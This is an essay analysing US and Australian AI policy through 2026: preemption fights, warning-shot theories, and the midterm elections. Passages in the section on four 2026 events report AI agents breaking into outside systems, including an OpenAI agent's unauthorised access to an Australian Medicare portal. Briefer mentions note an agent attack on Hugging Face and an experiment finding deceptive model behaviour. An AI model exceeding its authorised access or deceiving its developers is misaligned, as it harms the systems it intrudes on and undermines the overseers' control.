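Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, concluded that the policy window had been too small for what AI safety advocates wanted to achieve. Many of them wanted binding rules against dangers that had mostly not appeared yet, such as AI that could help someone make a biological weapon. Companies would have felt the costs of such rules immediately, while voters would have noticed few benefits for years. Opponents of SB 1047 mostly kept fighting it even after its sponsors made substantial concessions, and Leicht expected them to organise faster the next time.

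Leicht's main example of success is the AI safety institutes, government bodies that build expertise on advanced AI. They met little resistance, and Leicht thinks advocates might have done better to spend the first window funding and protecting them. The American institute outlasted both the Biden administration and the executive order, although the Trump administration renamed it and dropped the word "safety". Its survival fits Downs's argument that institutions created while public attention is high often outlast that attention.

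Ami Fields-Meyer, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, blames a lack of public demand. Fields-Meyer writes in The Contrarian that officials were trying to solve AI's problems without "a real mandate from the public" because the average American did not yet know enough about AI. Fields-Meyer, now a political strategist who wants Democrats to campaign against large technology companies, believes that mandate now exists.

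These explanations lead to different advice. Leicht's implies that advocates should have asked for less, and Fields-Meyer's that they needed more voters to care. There is some evidence for each:

- Most people already wanted to slow AI down in 2023, so favourable opinion was not what was missing. If few people would vote on the issue, which seems likely given how low AI still ranked in 2026, Culpepper would expect companies to win, and this supports Fields-Meyer.
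- Newsom signed the narrower SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047. This supports Leicht, though not conclusively, because AI had become more prominent by then and Newsom's experts had finished their report.
- The TAKE IT DOWN Act also asked for relatively little, and its easy passage fits Grossmann's view that a proposal with few opponents can pass whether or not it is at the centre of public debate.

On Kingdon's account, a third explanation is that nobody had a federal bill ready. The licensing plan from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley was only an outline. Advocates can fix this before the next wave of attention, whichever of the other two explanations is right.

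### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill by one vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. This was an unusually broad form of preemption because Congress offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. The ban got far less attention than the bill's tax cuts and cuts to health programmes. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it.

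Opposition grew over the following weeks among state attorneys general, Republican governors and child safety campaigners. Supporters in the Senate tied the ban to federal broadband money and then tried to shorten it to five years, but that compromise collapsed the day before the vote. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Senators were less united than the tally suggests. Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after the compromise failed. Senators who vote for a provision that is certain to lose are blamed for supporting it and gain nothing.

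By November, supporters had revived the proposed ban on state AI laws and hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, found Republicans openly split over the ban, with some of Trump's prominent allies worried about jobs, children and states' rights. In December, party leaders left it out of the bill. Later that month, Trump pursued much the same aim by executive order, telling his administration to sue states over their AI laws and withhold federal funds from them.

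States continued to enact AI laws after Trump signed the executive order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois enacted its own law the following July. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Sanders and Schneier (2026) go too far in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* when they write that the order "neutered" the states' ability to regulate AI. The threat of a lawsuit may have discouraged other states from introducing bills, but that effect is hard to measure.

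Culpepper's theory fits the ban's history well in one respect, since the ban succeeded as one provision among hundreds in a large bill and failed once people were arguing about it in public. But Culpepper defines salience as an issue's importance to the *average* voter, and by that measure AI still had low salience in 2025. The attention that mattered seems to have come from governors, state officials, activists and reporters. Public opinion may have helped defeat the ban indirectly. Sanders and Schneier cite a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. A senator who knew this could expect a backlash if opponents told voters about the ban.

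Baumgartner and Jones's point that people who can't get what they want in one venue try another explains the ending better. Opponents of the ban had pressured Congress through state governments. When Congress refused to pass the ban, supporters turned to the president.

### Blocking laws and writing them

The two cases suggest that public attention can block a law more easily than it can help pass one. One reason is that a bill must survive every stage to become law. Suppose there are six stages and the bill has an 80% chance at each, independently of the others. Its overall chance is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Campaigners who make one stage certain raise that only to about 33%, while opponents who block the bill at any one stage reduce it to zero.

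Gilens and Page's data support the same conclusion. The think tank Demos summarises their study as showing that majorities who want to keep a policy will probably succeed, while even large majorities who want to change one probably will not. Bashir notes that when average citizens disagreed with elites, the citizens were more likely to favour the status quo. This may partly explain why they won about as often as elites did.

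But the ban on state laws was itself a proposed change, and most proposed changes fail. Only a few percent of bills introduced in Congress become law, so we would usually learn almost nothing from one more failure. This failure is better evidence than most because the House had already approved the ban, the president's party controlled both chambers, and the rest of the budget bill became law. Two defeats of the same idea within six months are still a small sample.

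Attention has also clearly produced laws in some cases, such as the crime law of 1968 and the emergency laws of 2001, 2008 and 2020. Baumgartner and colleagues think that people who newly join a debate usually want to change existing policy. Supporters of AI regulation have both sought change, when they tried to pass SB 1047, and opposed it, when they tried to stop preemption. Attention may have hurt them on SB 1047 and helped them on preemption.

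Better evidence could come from the states, where legislators often introduce similar AI bills in the same year. Researchers could compare those that got a lot of news coverage with those that got little. If attention mainly blocks laws, well-publicised bills should fail more often whatever they contain. If it mainly moves power from companies to voters, as Culpepper argues, publicity should help bills that regulate AI companies and hurt bills that protect them from regulation. Researchers would have to measure coverage before a bill's prospects became clear, since reporters write more about bills that look likely to pass. They would also have to count provisions that leaders quietly dropped before any vote, or they would miss many of the cases in which attention affected the outcome.

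A new attempt at preemption in the Congress that opens in January 2027 would be another test. If preemption passed inside a large spending bill that hardly anyone had read, Culpepper's account would look stronger. A standalone law requiring companies to test frontier models, passed while voters were paying close attention, would be evidence that public attention can help produce AI rules as well as block them. A compromise that combined federal safety rules with preemption would be much harder to interpret, because each side could reasonably claim that attention had worked in its favour.

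## Whether a crisis would bring attention in time

Attention can also arrive suddenly, after a disaster. Many people who expect the law to lag behind AI also expect it to catch up quickly once AI does visible damage, because legislators find victims much harder to ignore than forecasts. People who worry about AI use the term "warning shot" for a small disaster or near miss that reveals a larger danger. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* illustrates the idea with a routine blood test. Its author had ignored a known health risk for months but changed habits almost immediately after seeing the results.

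### Planes and reactors

The usual precedents are aviation and nuclear power. On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency in August 1958, after two more mid-air collisions that spring. The law was signed about three months after the bill was introduced, but nearly 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision, longer than the two-year term of a Congress.

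A reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down on March 28, 1979. The accident released little radiation, and researchers have found no deaths that they can clearly attribute to it. A presidential commission published its report that October, and the federal regulator tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning.

Both industries already had a federal regulator, and investigators could work out what had gone wrong. Both could also survive another accident. A warning about loss of control would have to alarm people without being the catastrophe itself, and come early enough to leave time to pass a law.

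### A bet on Congress

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, put money on this view in August 2023. In the foundation's *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (2023), he compared public awareness of AI to awareness of Covid in January 2020, when most people had heard of it but were carrying on as usual. He expected an event within 12 to 18 months to change this, as the news that the actor Tom Hanks had caught the virus did in March 2020. He expected Congress to then set aside its other plans and act, as it had with the CARES Act.

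Hammond agreed to pay Ezra Brodey $800 if no "major AI regulation" became law by January 10, 2025, and Brodey agreed to pay $400 if one did. Risking $800 to win $400 makes financial sense only for someone who puts the chance of such a law above two in three. The post describes the chance less confidently, as one that "may not be high in absolute terms". The terms were generous to Hammond because the law did not have to be good or comprehensive, and it could concern any one of several areas, from data rights to training runs.

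Hammond seems to have lost. By December 2024 Congress had gone from urgency to a hands-off approach, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). Senator Chuck Schumer said he and House Speaker Mike Johnson had agreed to pass AI legislation by the end of the year, but Senate Republicans walked away after the elections. A RAND Forecasting Initiative question with a later deadline, *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates AI before January 1, 2026*, also resolved as "No".

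The bet depended on an alarming event happening and Congress responding to it. Nothing on the scale of the pandemic happened in those 17 months, so the result is weak evidence of how Congress behaves after a shock and better evidence that a well-informed person can expect a shock too soon.

### Leicht's case against waiting

Anton Leicht, who thought AI safety advocates had asked for too much in 2023 and 2024, also thinks they count too much on a future crisis. Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* describes several ways a crisis could fail to help them.

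Rapid progress might bring no early shock. Safeguards on AI models may stop most amateurs from doing harm, in which case the public would not see a series of small incidents. The first people to get past the safeguards would then be skilled and determined, and the first visible harm could be enormous. Job losses could also be too gradual to make news if companies hired slightly fewer graduates each year.

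Leicht thinks near misses rarely change politics either. If a test catches a dangerous model before release, or a suspicious supplier refuses to sell a pathogen to an AI agent, the story will be useful in presentations but probably won't make national headlines. If AI makes a disaster more likely every year without causing one, voters will have no event to react to.

Even when AI causes harm, people may learn of its role too late. After a large cyberattack, the public first sees the power cuts and ransom demands, and investigators may need months to establish that the attackers used AI. By then legislators may have passed a law on network security and turned to other issues. Leicht compares this with Covid, where serious discussion of a possible laboratory leak began only after the disease had killed millions.

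Leicht also worries that the first shock will draw attention to the wrong problem. AI companies work hardest to prevent the worst harms, so the first shock may be something more ordinary, such as a deepfake that causes a stock market panic. The experts and interest groups for that problem would then take over the debate. A wave of layoffs, for example, would bring in unions and employers, many of whom distrust the people now working on frontier AI. Leicht suspects that the first shock matters most, because politicians form their opinions then and are already committed to them when later shocks come.

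### Elmore's three conditions

Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of frontier AI. Elmore's *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a disaster changes minds only if people already have the ideas they need to interpret it. An event works as a warning shot when:

1. it provides evidence that a person already knew would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action;
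2. the person can recognise this quickly;
3. it points to an appropriate next step.

Elmore imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a bad software update. Some relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest, and the next such event worries them less. The blood test succeeded where such a crisis would fail because its author already knew what the numbers meant and how to respond.

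Experts can fail to meet these conditions too. Elmore writes that AI safety researchers had agreed that deceptive behaviour by a model would be a reason to stop development, but that when an Anthropic experiment found such behaviour, they argued about whether it was what they had meant.

The conditions are hard to test, since anyone can explain a failed warning by saying that the public was not ready. The writer Gwern, quoted in a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, makes a similar complaint about the whole idea of warning shots. If an event counts as a warning shot only when it convinces people, then the claim that a warning shot will convince them is true by definition.

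A crisis may not be necessary either. *Go Mobilize*, a study of protests against genetically modified crops, finds that campaigners won a de facto moratorium in Europe in the late 1990s without any clear incident involving the crops to serve as a warning. But an earlier crisis, "mad cow disease", had damaged Europeans' trust in food regulators, which may have helped the campaigners.

### Four tests in 2026

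The events of 2026 make it possible to check some of these arguments.

| Event | Became public | Main political response | Legal force by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | April 7 | US executive order, June 2 | Voluntary for AI companies |
| OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal | September 24 | Government accepts a review's recommendations, November 10 | None yet; bill planned for 2027 |
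| Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic | September 8 | Dozens of members of Congress call for action that week | None |
| Several companies' agents breaking into outside systems | From July | White House Accord, September 29 | Voluntary |

Anthropic (2026) announced its Mythos model alongside Project Glasswing, a joint effort with companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft to secure critical software. Mythos was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic at first gave only a few organisations access. Ten days after the announcement, White House officials met Anthropic's Dario Amodei. In May, President Trump called off signing an executive order, saying he disliked parts of it, and on June 2 he signed a weaker version. It asks companies to let the government test models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other partners get them, compared with 90 days in an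 earlier draft.

There is good evidence that Mythos affected the order. *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration had been more hands-off until Anthropic unveiled the model. But according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*, Mythos sped up work on AI policy that had already begun. iTnews' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* also reports that the government had been running voluntary tests of models for a few years. Mythos therefore probably explains the order's timing and its focus on hacking better than it explains why the administration wanted a policy at all.

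This counts against Leicht's claim about near misses, because Mythos prompted the White House to act in eight weeks without an attack. But it supports his worry that a shock in one area leads to a fix in that area only. The order contains nothing of substance about loss of control, and it rules out using its terms to create a mandatory licence. It opens by promising not to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation" (White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*).

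On June 18 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August and told the government on September 10, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks later, 98 days after it happened. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

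Leicht was right that AI's role could emerge late. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's systems had missed the breach. OpenAI found it during a review that it started after its agent's July attack on Hugging Face, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Without that earlier incident, Australians might never have heard about this one. But the political opportunity survived the delay, because the news was that an AI agent had done it, and hardly anyone would have cared about a minor intrusion into health statistics otherwise. The opportunity came when people learned the cause, whereas Leicht expects it to come, and mostly pass, around the time of the harm itself.

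A rapid review followed, and on November 10 Albanese accepted all its recommendations. AI companies will have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, and a new regulator will evaluate models and impose penalties, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government will also consider changes to criminal law.

Australia might have legislated anyway. It already had an AI Safety Institute, and it created an Office of AI in July, before it knew about the breach. In September an assistant minister said that the breach had confirmed the government's existing priorities, and that a bill on AI safety standards would reach Parliament by the end of the year and pass in early 2027 (The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*). By November, the government planned to introduce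 a bill in 2027. If this is the same bill, the breach hasn't sped it up. The clearest sign that the breach influenced the bill is mandatory reporting, which addresses what went wrong in September, when OpenAI could decide for itself whether and when to tell anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic told Parliament that they would welcome such a law.

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The thread drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). Senior colleagues at Anthropic publicly backed him. Ted Cruz, who had led the Senate's attempt to ban state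 AI laws a year earlier, called the thread "highly concerning".

Politicians named Coxon when they called for action, so the link between event and response is easy to see here. It is less clear why the response was so large. Two days after the thread, Anthropic said it had stopped several attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons, as The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* recounts. Voters were already angry about data centres, and an election was eight weeks away. The Hugging Face attack had also given people a recent example of an AI agent acting against its developer's intentions. Coxon's post might have attracted much less notice a year earlier.

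Congress did not meet Elmore's third condition because its members had not agreed on a next step. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) lists ideas including a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, a pause on advanced AI, a special session and a new select committee. Democrats Sam Liccardo, George Whitesides and Lori Trahan asked Johnson to cancel the coming recess until the House passed bipartisan AI measures, according to TRT Haber's *ABD Temsilciler Meclisinde yapay zekaya ilişkin endişeler nedeniyle oturumların sürdürülmesi çağrısı*. The House had four working days left before the election. Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centres, which is close to Leicht's prediction that attention would go to a different problem.

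Not everyone took the warning seriously. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

Three weeks after Coxon's post, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it does not settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

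On December 3 the administration and the companies agreed on the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

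Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, treats the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. The accord's wording supports this, because the companies promise controls to stop their models from hacking into systems or gaining access in unintended ways. But nobody can say which incident mattered most, or whether Coxon's post mattered at all. Trump also wanted to show before the midterms that the industry could police itself, and a voluntary deal weakens the argument for a law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

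The accord is mixed evidence on whether the first shock matters most. It covers alignment, biological and chemical threats, and outside audits as well as hacking, so later incidents widened the June response to Mythos. But the administration chose voluntary measures in September, as it had in June.

### Preparing for the next one

The earlier race between a law and a date can be extended to a law that has to wait for a crisis. Suppose that the median date for a sufficiently alarming crisis is *c* years away, and that the crisis has its own constant yearly chance, independent of transformative AI. With *m* the years to the median for transformative AI and *L* the years the law takes, as before, a law that legislators start only after the crisis arrives first with probability

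P = m/(m + c) × 2^(−L/m)

The chance that a crisis leads to a law before transformative AI arrives is the chance that the crisis comes first, multiplied by the chance that the law then arrives in time. With transformative AI three years away, a crisis one year away and a law that takes one year, the result is about 60%. Having a bill ready that takes three months raises it to about 71%. Starting the one-year law today, without waiting for a crisis, gives 79%.

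Those percentages assume that the law passes. If it has a one-in-three chance of passing today, the 79% falls to 26%, and waiting for a crisis would be better if the crisis guaranteed passage. None of the four events in 2026 came close to guaranteeing a law in the United States. The assumption of independence also makes waiting look better than it is, because the worst incidents will probably come from the most capable systems, when little time remains.

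Preparation can reduce *L* and improve the law. In 2023 Hammond advised getting policy ideas "shovel-ready", much as Kingdon's account of policy windows implies. Proposals alone would not have been enough in September 2026, when members of Congress had too many. Supporters also need to agree in advance on which bill to push first, and that bill should cover more than a repeat of the latest incident.

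Governments need a way to find out quickly when AI has caused harm, and Leicht wants policy organisations to invest much more in this. In the Medicare breach, for example, the government learned of the incident from the company responsible, 12 weeks late. A reporting duty helps only if the company has noticed the incident, so agencies also need their own investigators. Leicht also recommends forming alliances with unions, AI ethicists and other groups before a crisis, since nobody knows which group's issue it will bring to public attention.

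Legislators can also write powers in advance that a crisis would activate, but using them would require experienced inspectors and settled tests, and AI has fewer of both than aviation or nuclear power. The six companies that signed the accord have until the end of December to hire outside auditors, who will start checking the companies' controls a month before the minimum standards for those controls are due.

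## AI in the 2026 US midterm elections

Five weeks after the White House accord, voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. Democrats generally want stricter rules for AI companies than a voluntary deal. They will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats. By December 4 they had won 260 of the 435 House seats, with two Louisiana runoffs remaining, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*.

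Elections change a legislature's agenda partly by changing who sits in it and who chairs its committees. They also change what the remaining members fear, because those members have seen colleagues lose and have theories about why. A senator who believes that AI money ended a colleague's career will be just as cautious whether or not it did.

### The AI super PACs

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light national rules in place of state laws. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic and its chief executive Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules. Just after the election, NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million and that 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed had won, with two races still uncalled. Public First had spent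 more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates had won.

Those are win rates of 85% and 59%, but they mostly reflect which candidates each group picked. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, many of whom had little record on AI. House incumbents normally win re-election more than 90% of the time, so in a typical year a group could beat 85% by giving only to incumbents, even if its money changed no votes.

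About half of Leading the Future's money, $27.38 million, went to primaries, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which summarises TechCrunch's reporting. Money can matter more in primaries because the primary for a safe seat usually decides who wins the seat. In April the group promised $1.5 million to three Republicans in reliably Republican districts, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. One of the three, Aaron Flint of Montana, lost the general election in November.

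Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive November races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which draws on a WIRED article. The group and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Public First also backed several Republicans who lost.

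Some of the winners may disappoint the donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but came out in favour of state AI rules that the donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Voters also may not have known that AI was at stake. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that both networks' ads largely avoided the subject. A better test of the money's influence would be whether members who benefited from it vote differently on AI from otherwise similar members, but the new Congress has not voted on anything yet.

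### Alex Bores

Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and computer scientist who was the main author of the RAISE Act. Bores announced a run for the US House in October 2025, in the same week as Scott Wiener, the author of California's AI safety bills (Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*). Bores was running for the Manhattan seat that Jerrold Nadler was giving up after 34 years, in a district so Democratic that the primary practically decides who represents it.

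Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent $15 million to support him. Supporters of AI regulation therefore outspent its opponents by nearly two to one, though some accounts attribute his loss to industry money. Super PACs spent $27 million on the race in total, according to Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race*.

On June 23 Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, won with 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 34%. Six other candidates shared the rest. In his concession speech, Bores called regulating AI "the fight of our time" (Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*).

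Lasher was hardly the industry's candidate, and someone who cared only about AI safety could reasonably have voted for either man. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Nadler and Governor Kathy Hochul, both of whom he had worked for, supported him, as did former mayor Mike Bloomberg.

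Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of a seat. That may be true, but one race can't separate the backlash from other effects. Candidates in crowded primaries often poll in single digits before voters know their names, and $15 million of friendly advertising would help most of them. Yet the attack ads could account for Lasher's whole margin if they moved about 2.6% of voters from Bores to him.

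The race's effect on other people's behaviour is easier to see. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to frighten lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out" on AI safety. But the primary also mobilised supporters of AI safety. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, having given the same amount earlier in the year. In October the investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said he would not donate again.

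### Two authors of state laws

Wiener won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi had held for nearly 40 years. Both finalists were Democrats, and Pelosi had endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan (Los Angeles Times, *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*, 2026). With 57% of the vote counted, he led 55% to 44% (KTVU, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*). Public First had given $3 million to a committee supporting him. But Wiener was also well known for his work on housing and LGBTQ+ rights, so people may have voted for him for reasons other than AI regulation.

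Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's AI law as a state legislator, won a US House seat by 56% to 41%. He beat Gabe Evans, a Republican who had won the district by less than one point in 2024, according to KUNC's *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win* (2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign. But on election night he said that voters had decided the race "at kitchen tables", where families were weighing the cost of groceries, gas and healthcare, according to Townhall's *Democrat Manny Rutinel Flips Colorado House Seat Blue* (2026).

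AI was not the main subject of Rutinel's primary either. A super PAC funded by Chris Larsen, a technology investor who supports AI regulation, spent $980,000 to support Rutinel, while groups that work to elect Latinos spent $3 million. Rutinel argued that a district that is about 40% Latino should have a Latino representative (KUNC's *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in Democratic primary* (2026)).

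These two wins are poor evidence that writing an AI law attracts votes, but somewhat better evidence that it doesn't ruin a candidate's chances, at least in San Francisco and in a very good year for Democrats. They probably matter more for Congress's expertise, since the House gains two members who have already drafted and negotiated AI laws. According to MeriTalk, Rutinel wants mandatory reports of critical incidents and independent reviews of major models before companies release them.

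### Forty votes for limits on data centres

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which has the most complete count for that day. Other published totals vary:

- Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives 45 measures. Its count dates from early the next morning, when five places had not yet reported.
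- Rosebud Consulting counts 44 approved restrictions, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).
- Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites the website Ballotpedia for at least 50 measures, with 46 of the 47 decided ones favouring limits. That total covers all of 2026, including votes before November.

Trackers probably also disagree about what counts as a data centre measure. Ballotpedia's list includes a vote in Port Washington, Wisconsin, on whether the city needs voters' approval for large tax districts. One Kansas measure concerned battery storage, and some of the Ohio votes were attempts to recall officials who had supported data centres. But the trackers agree on the one exception, Harwood, North Dakota, a town of under 1,000 people where voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings on large industrial projects.

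Many of the new limits on data centers are narrower than a ban. The most common type caps a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and others last only 180 days. Some places passed outright bans, including the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, where more than three-quarters of voters approved them. Ohio has no statewide ban, but campaigners are collecting signatures for one, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

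The forty-to-one result overstates how united the country is. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, and citizens started more than half of these measures (Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026)). A vote in a randomly chosen town would probably be closer, though polls suggest opponents would still win in most places.

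### Texas and Ohio

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, increasingly restricted data centres as the election approached. On June 10 he ordered a review of their effects on the grid and household bills. He paused new grid connections on August 3 and halted state permits on September 21, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Environmental Permitting* (2026) links his actions to rural residents near the new sites, an important group of voters in a midterm year. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws.

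Abbott lost the election, and ten days later his office told the state's environmental regulator that the grid operator had finished gathering information about the effects on communities. The regulator then resumed issuing permits, although the grid operator was not due to report its full findings until December 10 (HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026)). Developers are now rushing to get approvals before Hinojosa takes office in January, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*.

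Abbott halted permits six weeks before facing the voters and let them resume ten days after losing, without waiting for the review's findings. He had always described the pause as temporary, so he may have decided that the review had gone far enough. But the timing looks a lot like fear of voters, and it suggests how quickly a policy based on that fear can disappear. If the legislature had put the pause into a statute, Abbott could not have ended it alone.

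In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown ran ads calling the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and won 50% to 45.1%. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University whose institute polled the state on data centres, cautioned against attributing Brown's win directly to opposition to them.

Brown's ads do not appear to have made data centres unusually important to Ohio's voters. According to the Cato Institute, 55% of them called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, compared with 57% in Texas and 56% nationally. The winners in both Ohio and Texas had campaigned hard against data centres. The ads could still have won over people who already cared about the issue.

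### Whether AI decided votes

The Democrats also won Senate seats in South Carolina, Kansas, Iowa and Maine. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) attributes their success mainly to anger about the cost of living and corruption. In Texas, about two in ten voters told the AP Voter Poll that inflation had caused them severe hardship, and about three-quarters of those voters backed the Democrat for the Senate (Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026)). A national swing of this size could explain the Texas and Ohio results even if data centres had no effect on them.

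The best evidence that data centres affected votes is an August survey of 1,000 adults. The researchers described it in an article for The Conversation, which Talking Points Memo (2026) republished. In the survey, 65% of respondents opposed a local data centre, as did 52% of Republicans. Among opponents, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. The link between opposition and voting plans remained when the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics.

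That rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that Democrats both dislike data centres and vote Democratic. But the survey can't show which came first. President Trump had promoted data centres for months, so someone who had turned against him over petrol prices might then have turned against data centres too. The researchers say only that Republicans' ties to the AI industry "may have contributed" to the losses. CBS News reports that in exit polls, most people who voted Republican also opposed having a data centre nearby, which suggests a limit to any such effect.

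Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not seem to have decided how people voted outside some local races and ballot measures. This seems right. Hashim writes for Transformer, which takes AI risk seriously, so he had some reason to want the opposite conclusion.

Politicians may respond to a stronger version of the story. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to fear voters on AI much more than the industry's money. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Leading the Future's spokesman said that AI regulation still needs 60 votes in the Senate, and that anyone serious about passing it should build a broad coalition.

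### What a vote against a data centre is for

Most people who vote against a data centre are not asking for rules on frontier AI. When the researchers behind the August survey asked for reasons in people's own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or its industry. (The four figures add up to 66%, about the share who opposed data centres. If they are percentages of everyone surveyed, about one opponent in five distrusted AI or the industry.)

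The outgoing Congress has begun to respond to these complaints without addressing AI safety. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would change federal permitting and direct energy regulators to protect households from costs caused by data centres. No bill on frontier AI has come close to that many votes. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill advanced on November 9 still faced amendments and a final vote.

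Limits on data centres might still affect frontier AI by accident, because training and running models takes enormous computing power. The morning after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data centre capacity, according to Hashim. The moratoria could slow AI development a little and give legislators more time. But companies can build elsewhere. Google, for example, announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia, according to the Cato Institute.

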